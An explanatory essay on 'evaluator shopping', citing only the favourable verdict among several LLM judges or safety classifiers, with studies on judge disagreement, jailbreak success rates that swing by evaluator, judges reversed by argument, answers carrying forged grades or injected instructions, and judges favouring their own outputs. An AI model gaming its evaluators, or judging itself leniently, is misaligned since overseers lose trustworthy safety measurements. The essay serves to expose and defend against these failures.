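# Shopping among AI evaluators for a favourable verdict

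## What evaluator shopping is

Evaluator shopping means submitting the same material to several automated evaluators and citing only the one that returned the desired verdict. An automated evaluator is any system that returns a verdict or a score, such as a filter that labels messages as toxic or a language model that grades essays. Companies and researchers rely on these systems because human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators often return different results for the same material, so a person who can choose among them can sometimes find one that gives the result they want.

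Suppose a company wants to announce that its chatbot is safe. Its engineers collect the chatbot's answers to several hundred dangerous requests and give them to five LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade, compare or label outputs. Four judges return "unsafe" and one returns "safe". The company publishes the "safe" verdict, names the judge that gave it, and leaves out the other four. Every sentence in the announcement is true, but the company would have published much the same announcement if any one of the five had returned "safe", so a reader who takes it for the result of a single test gives it too much weight.

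The company is fictional, but the tools it uses are common. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, gives scores that "LLM-based grading models" produced by checking answers against OpenAI's policies. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Neither card is a case of shopping, but the choice of judge can reverse a result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes two judges that ranked the safety of the same two chatbots in opposite order.

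### How an automated verdict is made

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It first computes a score for each category, and a rule then turns the scores into a label. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a safety filter for language models, sets out the arithmetic. The model gives each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" a raw score. If $d$ is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe", the probability that the text is unsafe is

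$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The text counts as unsafe if this probability reaches a threshold τ, which the operator can set anywhere between 0 and 1. If the raw score for "unsafe" is one point higher than the score for "safe", the probability is about 0.73. The same output then fails the text at a threshold of 0.5 and passes it at 0.8. Many operators use 0.5, but only by convention. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used classifiers best balanced missed harms against false alarms at a threshold of around 0.1.

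Grading with an LLM judge takes more steps. *Model Grading*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, describes a typical process. The software fills a template with the original question, the answer under test, a grading criterion and instructions. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. The software then uses a search pattern to find the last grade in that text, converts it into a number and averages the numbers across items. If the pattern finds no grade, the software leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average.

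Developers train a reward model to read a request and a response and return a single number as the response's score. They usually use these scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. A score becomes a verdict only when someone compares it with another response's score or sets a minimum. The right minimum can depend on how the score will be used. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), the threshold for accepting a response rises from 0.260 when a system draws 4 candidates to 0.748 when it draws 32, because each extra draw gives a poor response another chance to pass.

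In all three kinds of evaluator, the verdict comes from a model and the choices made around it. Together these make up the evaluator's configuration, and changing any part of it in effect produces a different evaluator.

| Part of the configuration | What someone could change |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Which model; a dated version or an alias for the latest one; which company hosts it |
| Material shown | The last answer or the whole conversation; with or without a reference answer |
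| Prompt | Wording, length, grading criteria, worked examples |
| Unit of judgement | One answer or a pair; one criterion or a whole rubric; one item or a batch |
| Order | Which option comes first |
| Rating scale | Pass/fail, 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 100; whether partly right answers earn credit |
| Threshold | The score that separates a pass from a fail |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the output is), random seed, maximum length |
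| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers |
| Parsing rule | How software extracts the grade; whether it drops, repeats or fails unreadable outputs |
| Combination | How many repeat runs; how runs, graders and items add up to one verdict |

No standard sets these choices. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, observe that researchers typically pick the prompt, scale and model by intuition. They combined ten models with three prompts and four rating scales to build 120 judges for a single rating task. Even a choice in the table that looks like a technicality can matter. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the better of two answers. The judge's picks captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought over random choice when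 it scored each answer separately, and 61.2% when it compared the two directly.

Some settings change without anyone choosing them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran its judges at each vendor's default reasoning effort. The DeepSeek model's default was "high" on DeepSeek's own service, but the study reached the model through an intermediary, OpenRouter, where the default was undocumented. In Inspect, if the user names no grader, the model under test grades itself.

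### Three conditions

Evaluator shopping has taken place when three things are true:

- someone obtained several verdicts on the same thing;
- the choice of which verdict to cite depended on what the verdicts were;
- the audience did not learn of the rest.

The term adapts "opinion shopping", an older term from accounting. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* recounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses it for a firm's search for an auditor who will support an accounting method that helps the firm meet its reporting objectives, even if the method makes its reporting less reliable. That definition depends on the firm's purpose, but the three conditions leave purpose out because the audience forms the same false impression whatever the purpose was.

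If the company discloses all five verdicts to its audience, it has openly sought a second opinion. It may still argue for the "safe" verdict, perhaps by saying that the other four judges mistook fiction for instructions, and readers can weigh that argument knowing that four of the five judges disagreed. The company must also disclose abandoned attempts. In *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper on using language models in research, Kosch and Feger (2025) relay computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris's warning that studies are hard to replicate when researchers leave out the number and history of their unsuccessful prompts.

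Picking the judge that best matches human labels also means comparing several evaluators and discarding most of them, but the choice depends on a calibration set (items that already have trusted labels), not on the verdicts about the company's chatbot. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works this way. A language model writes several candidate graders, the user labels a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the graders whose verdicts best match those labels.

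This kind of selection is legitimate, but it leaves some room for shopping. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges with almost equal accuracy could differ sharply in whether their errors were wrongful passes or wrongful fails, so a company could choose the most lenient of several judges that match the labels about equally well. The labels also reflect the views of the people who made them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which used Thai bar exam essays, three human examiners disagreed over a point that the exam regulations leave open. One gave a contested answer 1 mark, and the others gave it 7 and 8. A judge that marked like the strict examiner would agree less with the panel's average, so a company looking for the best match would discard it. The company can at least state this bias in advance, and it cannot steer the result towards "safe"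 unless it also controls the labels.

Evaluator shopping requires several verdicts to choose from, and a panel produces only one. The company still runs five judges, but it combines their votes by a rule it fixed beforehand. The rule has to be exact. Suppose that two judges grade an answer correct, one partly correct and one incorrect, while the fifth returns something unreadable. Inspect's standard rule requires a grade to get votes from more than half of the whole panel, so the answer gets no grade. Under Inspect's alternative rule, the most common grade wins, so the answer is graded correct. A company that picks between these rules after counting the votes can again choose between two verdicts.

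Shopping also differs from writing text that fools a judge. A chatbot's answer might contain a forged grade, or an instruction to mark it correct. A shopper instead switches evaluators without altering what is being evaluated, so the two practices need different defences. For example, Inspect puts a fresh random code on the markers around each answer so that text inside the answer cannot pass for part of the grading form, but someone could still run five judges that work properly and quote only the most favourable verdict.

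### Hard cases

A researcher can shop for an evaluator by "fixing" one judge's prompt until the results look sensible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to show that a programme makes people eat less. The researcher has a language model read food diaries and judge whether each participant cut down. The first prompt shows no effect, so the researcher rewords the instructions, changes the output format, adjusts the temperature, and reports only the configuration that produces a significant result. Each rewording creates a new evaluator with a new verdict, so all three conditions hold. A sceptic who reruns the published configuration may well get the same numbers, since the researcher selected it for producing them. Kosch and Feger call this habit PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments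 to Reach Known Outcomes".

However, it would be too strict to forbid every change to a prompt after seeing its outputs, because a first prompt often misstates what its author wants. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build graders and noticed what they call criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade but change those criteria as they grade. Some participants went back and altered grades they had already given. Editing a prompt because it misgrades particular diaries whose right answer is known is calibration, whereas editing it because the programme seems not to work is shopping. Researchers can easily confuse the two in their own work, which is a good reason to take the official verdict from items that played no part in the editing.

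A user who asks a second chatbot because the first one flattered them is getting an ordinary second opinion, since the user is also the audience and knows about both verdicts. It becomes shopping if the user later shows a colleague the harsher review as though it were the only one. A milder problem arises even in private, because someone who seeks another opinion only after praise will end up with a gloomier picture than the evaluators' answers as a whole support.

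Someone who stops at the first favourable answer is hard to fit into the definition. Suppose the company plans to try its five judges one at a time until one returns "safe", and the first does. The company publishes that verdict and has no contrary one to conceal. Yet it would have gone on to the next judge if the first had returned "unsafe". Under this plan, it publishes "safe" whenever at least one of the five would have passed the chatbot, so a bad chatbot is as likely to get through as if the company had run all five and picked a favourable verdict. The first condition therefore has to cover anyone who obtained several verdicts or would have done so had the early ones been unwelcome.

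### Why no bad intent is needed

Statisticians met the same problem in the analysis of experiments. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis on data $y$, where $\varphi$ stands for the analyst's choices about what to exclude, how to code it and what to compare:

- there is only one possible test, $T(y)$;
- the analyst picks one test from many before seeing the data, $T(y;\varphi)$;
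- the analyst runs one test but would have run another on different data, $T(y;\varphi(y))$;
- the analyst runs many tests and reports the best, which is fishing.

Gelman and Loken argue that many researchers who deny fishing did run only one test, but chose it partly on the basis of the data. Their denial usually implies that they chose the test in advance. Gelman and Loken's example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at maths problems about health care or about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one reasonable comparison without ever feeling that there was a choice.

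A safety team might similarly read some of the chatbot's answers, notice that many are refusals in unusual wording, and drop a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases. The reason is sound, but if the team had seen other answers, it might have found an equally sound reason to keep that judge and drop a different one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, apply the forking-paths idea to language models that label text for social scientists. They separate intentional from accidental "LLM hacking" and point out that some forks are default settings the researcher doesn't know about.

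Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value can fairly be asked what they would have done with other data, because a p-value describes what would happen with other data. They grant that criticising people on this basis may seem unfair. An evaluator's false pass rate, the probability that it passes something that should fail, likewise describes a procedure over many cases, and that procedure includes how someone came to use the evaluator. This also limits what disclosure can do. The American Statistical Association has said that readers need to know how many analyses researchers ran, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but considers this insufficient, because readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on other data. A company that truthfully reports its single verdict has still not said what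 it would have done if the verdict had been bad.

After a scandal over a food researcher's work, Gelman (2018) worried in *People are missing the point on Wansink* that a focus on misconduct lets researchers with poor methods conclude that their work is fine because they are honest. But Gelman and Loken acknowledge that having many possible analyses does little harm when real differences are large and measurement errors are small. Similarly, if every reasonable evaluator configuration returns the same verdict, the company gains nothing by choosing among them.

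## How far evaluators disagree about the same material

The opportunity to shop for a favourable verdict depends on how much evaluators disagree, which varies greatly by task. LLM judges mostly agree when they check answers against a known solution, but when they decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, changing the judge or even its instructions can reverse the result.

### Measuring disagreement

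Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators return the same verdict, whether they grade essays, flag toxic posts or detect AI-written text. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by luck. Two filters that each pass 95% of messages at random will agree on about 90% of them, simply because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

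Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each evaluator assigned passes and fails at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff use two further measures. The switch rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when only one part of the configuration changes. Leniency is the share of an evaluator's errors that are wrongful passes, so a judge with a leniency of 100% never fails anything that should pass.

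Suppose that two judges grade the same 100 answers, of which 80 deserve to pass and 20 deserve to fail. Each judge makes ten errors:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful passes | 9 | 1 |
| Wrongful fails | 1 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Leniency | 90% | 10% |
| False pass rate | 45% (9 of 20) | 5% (1 of 20) |
| Answers passed | 88 | 72 |

If the judges err on different answers, they disagree on 20 of the 100, so raw agreement is 80% and replacing one judge with the other gives a switch rate of 20%. Chance would produce agreement of 0.88 × 0.72 + 0.12 × 0.28, or about 67%, so kappa is only 0.40. A company that wanted a high score could choose Judge A and truthfully describe it as 90% accurate.

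Published agreement figures are comparable only if they count the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that experts had compared, a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap. If it produced agreement on a third of pairs, as Norman and colleagues estimate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figure also leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

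### Grading against a known answer

The most reassuring results come from Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of answer grading. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort made 60 judges. Each judge received the question, Gemini's answer and the verified solution, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. All 60 returned the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers.

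The accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate the judges are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the judges agreed, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict. They settled only the other 47 answers by hand, and average accuracy on those was 64.4%. But shopping for a favourable verdict depends on whether the judges agree, even if they are all wrong.

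The judges differed widely in the kinds of errors they made. Wrongful passes made up 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors and 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's, though the two models' accuracy differed by only 1.5 points. More detailed instructions made judges stricter. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

A 56-point gap in leniency has a much smaller effect on scores, because leniency describes only a judge's errors, and these judges made few. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's error counts, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly passed about 5.8% of answers and wrongly failed 0.2%, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly passed 1.8% and wrongly failed 2.6%. A company that switched from Terra to Flash would therefore raise the tested model's measured accuracy by about six points. That could lift the model past a close rival, but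 it would not make a poor model look excellent.

The switch rates show where that room lies. Each figure is the average share of verdicts that changed when only one choice changed:

| What changed | All 600 answers | The 47 disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

In the two rating tasks, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their 120 judges rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the ratings with those of human volunteers. On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points. The choice of judge mattered more for toxicity, where the two most different judges were 1.08 points apart, than for sentiment, where they were 0.43 apart. The volunteers also disagreed more about toxicity.

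Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variation across the two kinds of task. It also largely determined whether a judge rated too high or too low. The main exception was a toxicity scale from −3 to 3. Judges using it rated sentences as more toxic than people did, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral" when it is meant as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average by 0.93 points. Detoxify and Perspective, two widely used toxicity classifiers of an older kind, rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points below the human average.

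### Deciding what counts as harmful

Safety evaluations rarely have a verified solution to check against. Researchers often test a chatbot with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make it answer requests it would normally refuse. They report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attempt is marked as successful by an evaluator. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues scored eight jailbreak methods with three evaluators in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). One method had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under an LLM judge. It ranked first of the eight under the first two evaluators and last under the third.

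The keyword evaluator counts any reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 merely restated the request and gave no harmful information. However, the three evaluators have no fixed order of strictness. For another method, the classifier found no successes, while the LLM judge found a success rate of 37.3%. These gaps may partly arise because the evaluators did not all select the reply to score in the same way when a method produced several per request. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the full set, so their figures measure disagreement but cannot show which evaluator is most accurate.

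The choice of evaluator can also change which chatbot looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a case in which two judges ranked the same two models in opposite order. A rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. The company could have cited a real evaluation to call either model safer.

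Using one judge for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Let α be the true share of harmful replies, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured share of harmful replies will on average be

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

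*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the example of two systems that both produce harmful replies half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's, it reports harmful reply rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

Differences in style could cause such uneven errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic reply safer almost every time, while Command R more often preferred the one without it. These models are now old, and the effects were much smaller when the replies came from different chatbots. Still, a company with an apologetic chatbot would have had reason to prefer GPT-4 Turbo as its judge.

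In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the evaluator from that of the requests being tested. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own harmful requests and its own evaluator, and ran every evaluator on the replies to every set of requests. Each of 13 models answered each request once, so all five evaluators scored identical text. One benchmark's evaluator rated 97% of the replies to that benchmark's requests unsafe, while the other four rated between 12% and 45% of them unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the evaluator moved the score more than changing the requests did, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison only suggestive.

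All five benchmarks draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, but their evaluators define "unsafe" differently. The evaluator that returned 97% treats almost any answer to a forbidden request as unsafe, while the one that returned 12% counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. Both may be working as their designers intended, so much of the disagreement would remain even if neither made a mistake. A company can exploit this difference by publishing the percentage without the definition of "unsafe" used to produce it.

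An AI judge's verdicts can change with the wording of its prompt even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave all of them the same definition of harm. Some told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim and others to assess it as a whole, and some described the judge as an expert. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from surface wording. For example, the prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced higher rates than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer also depended on the wording.

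Agreement fell further when Zhang spread the prompts over three judge models, with an average kappa between configurations of 0.47, compared with 0.62 for one model. Zhang did not give every prompt to every model in this second experiment, so the results do not show how much of the drop came from the models. Zhang also had no human labels, so could not tell which wording was most accurate. This uncertainty is part of the attraction for a shopper, because no one can easily show that the chosen wording was wrong.

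### Replacing one judge with another

Companies have ordinary reasons to change judges, such as the release of a better model, but an upgrade still needs to be justified. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that newer or larger judges were often no more accurate. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human-labelled judgements. Of the 18 steps from one model to the next, only two improved accuracy significantly after statistical correction, and both were moves from the smallest Qwen3 to the second smallest. On two of the datasets, the largest Qwen3 scored slightly lower than the smallest.

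No judge was best on all four datasets, so a company could defend any of several judges by pointing to a dataset on which it did well. Yang and colleagues conclude that when a score moves after a change of judge, accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the new judge is more capable or has different biases. A company that upgrades its judge between two versions of its chatbot should therefore score both versions with the same judge before claiming progress.

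A company may also have to choose between its own model and a competitor's as the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked that same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer matters because a model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best ones. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even with detailed grading criteria, and that it is stronger for outputs the judge identified as its own.

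The evidence that judges favour other models from the same family is weaker. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, a simple comparison can confuse favouritism with real differences in quality. To avoid this, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge prefers its own family with how often other judges prefer that family. It found small effects in both directions: Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to control for difficulty and quality, and found no significant preference in any of three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also found no strong pattern. A judge that grades its own output therefore deserves more suspicion than one that grades another model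 from its family.

### Asking the same judge again

The simplest way to seek a different verdict is to run the same judge again. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from the provider's servers, where rounding and the grouping of requests can vary between runs. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models change 2% to 9% of their verdicts when simply rerun.

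These changes occur mostly on close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 pairs of answers at temperature zero. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in every run, so rerunning the whole test would not have changed the winner, but someone who wanted a particular verdict on one of the ten close pairs could probably have got it within a few tries.

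Even if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input, a shopper may be able to change that verdict by swapping the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but when they showed it each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen that position half the time. Swapping works less often on stronger judges, but MiniMax M2.7, the newest release in Yang and colleagues' audit, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

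People can also change an AI judge's verdict by arguing with it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers. When they repeated the question, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, none did. When they challenged each verdict by arguing for the rejected answer, 49% reversed. The most effective challenge, a claim that experts disagreed with the judge, reversed 74%. Where human labels existed, 64% of the reversals moved away from the answer that people preferred.

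In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts then changed, partly because many of the challenges supported the answer the judge had already chosen. The judges also moved towards the answer being argued for no more often than they did after a neutral request to reconsider. This suggests that the challenges mainly made the verdicts less stable and did not give the challenger precise control over them. But a shopper doesn't need precise control, because someone who dislikes a verdict can keep objecting until it changes and then stop. Both judges are older models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

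The judges reported high confidence in all their verdicts, so their confidence did not help predict which ones would reverse under challenge. Disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor. Where they had initially agreed, 43% of verdicts reversed, compared with 75% where they had disagreed.

### Subjective questions and close calls

A known correct answer makes it harder to shop for a favourable verdict only if the judges can use that answer. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. The two best judges reached kappas of 0.88 and 0.84 there, while no judge exceeded 0.51 on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences. But the weakest judges did worse on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, with kappas below 0.3, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges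 had an easier task because they could see the verified solution. A company that gives its judges the correct answers has fewer differing verdicts to choose from than one that asks them to work out the answers.

Some safety questions also leave more room for disagreement than others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. In Zhang's experiment, the choice of prompt moved the harmful rate for copyright requests by 39.6 points, perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text does harm. No other category's rate moved by more than 5.4 points. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it seems to account for most of the instability Zhang measured. The rate for harassment did not move at all, but only because the judge found no harmful replies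 to those requests under any prompt.

Choosing a favourable evaluator helps models in the middle of a ranking most. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest of the 13 models under every combination they compared, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Where there is a pass mark, the choice matters most for models that score close to it. Suppose a regulator allowed no more than 20% of replies to Zhang's requests to be harmful. GPT-4.1 would pass under all 12 prompts, since its rate never rose above 5.2%. DeepSeek V3 would fail under nine and pass under three, so its developer could get a pass by choosing one of those three.

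## How much a free choice weakens a verdict

A "safe" verdict is informative because an unsafe chatbot would probably have failed the test. If the company can choose among several judges after seeing their verdicts, an unsafe chatbot is much more likely to get a pass, and the published verdict loses much of its value. We can calculate the loss with basic probability.

### One pass out of five

Return to the company that ran five LLM judges and published the one favourable verdict. Let each judge pass a safe chatbot 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so that the false pass rate is 0.2. Assume for now that the judges err independently, meaning that a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another no more likely. An unsafe chatbot then fails any one judge with probability 0.8, and fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. In the other 67% of cases, at least one judge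 passes it. For $m$ judges with false pass rate $a$, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1 - (1 - a)^m$$

A company can offset stricter judges by trying more of them. With a false pass rate $a$ of 5%, an unsafe chatbot has a 23% chance of at least one pass from five judges, and a better than even chance from 14. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons lower $a$ until the overall chance of a false pass is acceptable again.

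To see what a reader should believe, it helps to use odds, which are the probability that the chatbot is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. Bayes' rule says that a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the chatbot is safe}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it is unsafe}}$$

If the company named one judge in advance and that judge passed the chatbot, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. A reader who started at even odds should now think the chatbot 82% likely to be safe.

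If the company would have published a pass from any of the five judges, the evidence is only that at least one of them passed the chatbot. A safe chatbot almost always gets at least one pass, but an unsafe one does so 67% of the time, so the multiplier is about 1.5. The same reader should move only from 50% to 60%.

If the company had published all five verdicts, the reader would have seen one pass and four fails. A safe chatbot gets that result with probability 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or 0.00045, and an unsafe one with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The reader's odds that the chatbot is safe would fall roughly 900-fold, leaving a probability of about 0.1%. Publishing only the pass hides this strong evidence of danger and leaves the reader with what looks like good evidence that the chatbot is safe.

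### Judges that make the same mistakes

Real judges do not err independently. Several may pass the same harmful answer because its tone is polite and cautious. In their audit of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model to describe the errors shared by repeated votes from the same judge. Applied to this example, the model lets the chance of a pass vary around the average of 20% from one unsafe chatbot to the next, so that some pass with most judges and others with almost none. The correlation $\rho$ between the judges' verdicts on unsafe chatbots ranges from 0, when the judges are independent, to 1, when they always agree.

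The model has a simple consequence for someone who tries one judge after another. Once an unsafe chatbot has failed $k$ judges, the chance that the next one passes it is

$$\frac{a(1 - \rho)}{1 - \rho + k\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.4, the first judge passes an unsafe chatbot 20% of the time. If the chatbot fails, the second judge passes it 12% of the time, and after four failures the fifth judge passes it 5.5% of the time. The chance of failing all five is 0.80 × 0.88 × 0.914 × 0.933 × 0.945, or 57%, so an unsafe chatbot has a 43% chance of at least one pass. A safe chatbot gets at least one pass 98.5% of the time, so the multiplier is about 2.3.

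| Judges tried | Unsafe chatbot gets a pass, independent judges | Odds multiplier | Unsafe chatbot gets a pass, correlation 0.4 | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% | 1.9 |

Correlation therefore limits what a shopper can gain. It also makes the hidden verdicts less informative, because four judges that tend to agree provide less evidence than four independent ones. At a correlation of 0.4, seeing one pass and four fails would cut the odds about 7-fold instead of 900-fold, so the company would still have hidden evidence against the verdict it reported.

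The beta-binomial model fitted the repeated votes well. When Yang and colleagues used it to predict the accuracy of majority votes on two datasets, the median errors were 0.008 and 0.004, compared with 0.078 and 0.093 when they assumed the votes were independent. Different judges with different error rates may not fit the model as well. But whatever the pattern of errors, the chance of at least one false pass is no lower than the false pass rate of the most lenient judge and no higher than the sum of all the judges' rates. For five judges at 20% each, the chance is between 20% and 100%. It would reach 100% if exactly one of the five passed each unsafe chatbot, so a shopper does best with judges that make different mistakes.

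### Picking the highest score

Many evaluators return a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose that each judge's score for the chatbot equals the true value plus an error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. One judge named in advance is right on average. The highest of several scores is too high on average, by an amount that depends on how many there are:

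| Scores to choose from | Average error of the highest, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the standard deviation is 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, the best of five scores overstates the chatbot's safety by 4.7 points on average, and the best of ten by 6.2. Most of the overstatement comes from the first few tries.

When judges' errors are correlated, part of the error raises or lowers every judge's score by the same amount, and choosing among the judges gains nothing from that part. If any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the part that differs between judges has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, so the average gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. In the example, a correlation of 0.4 reduces the gain from five judges to 3.6 points, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.5.

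A shopper who needs to clear a pass mark cares about the chance of an unusually high score more than about the average gain. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a standard formula for this. The chance that the highest of $k$ scores is more than $z$ standard deviations too high is

$$\mathbb{E}_H\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1 - r}}\right)^k\right]$$

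Here $H$ is the shared part of the error, which is also normally distributed, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The remaining errors are independent once $H$ is fixed, so the formula uses the result for a fixed $H$ and averages it over all possible values of $H$. When $r = 0$, it reduces to the formula for independent judges.

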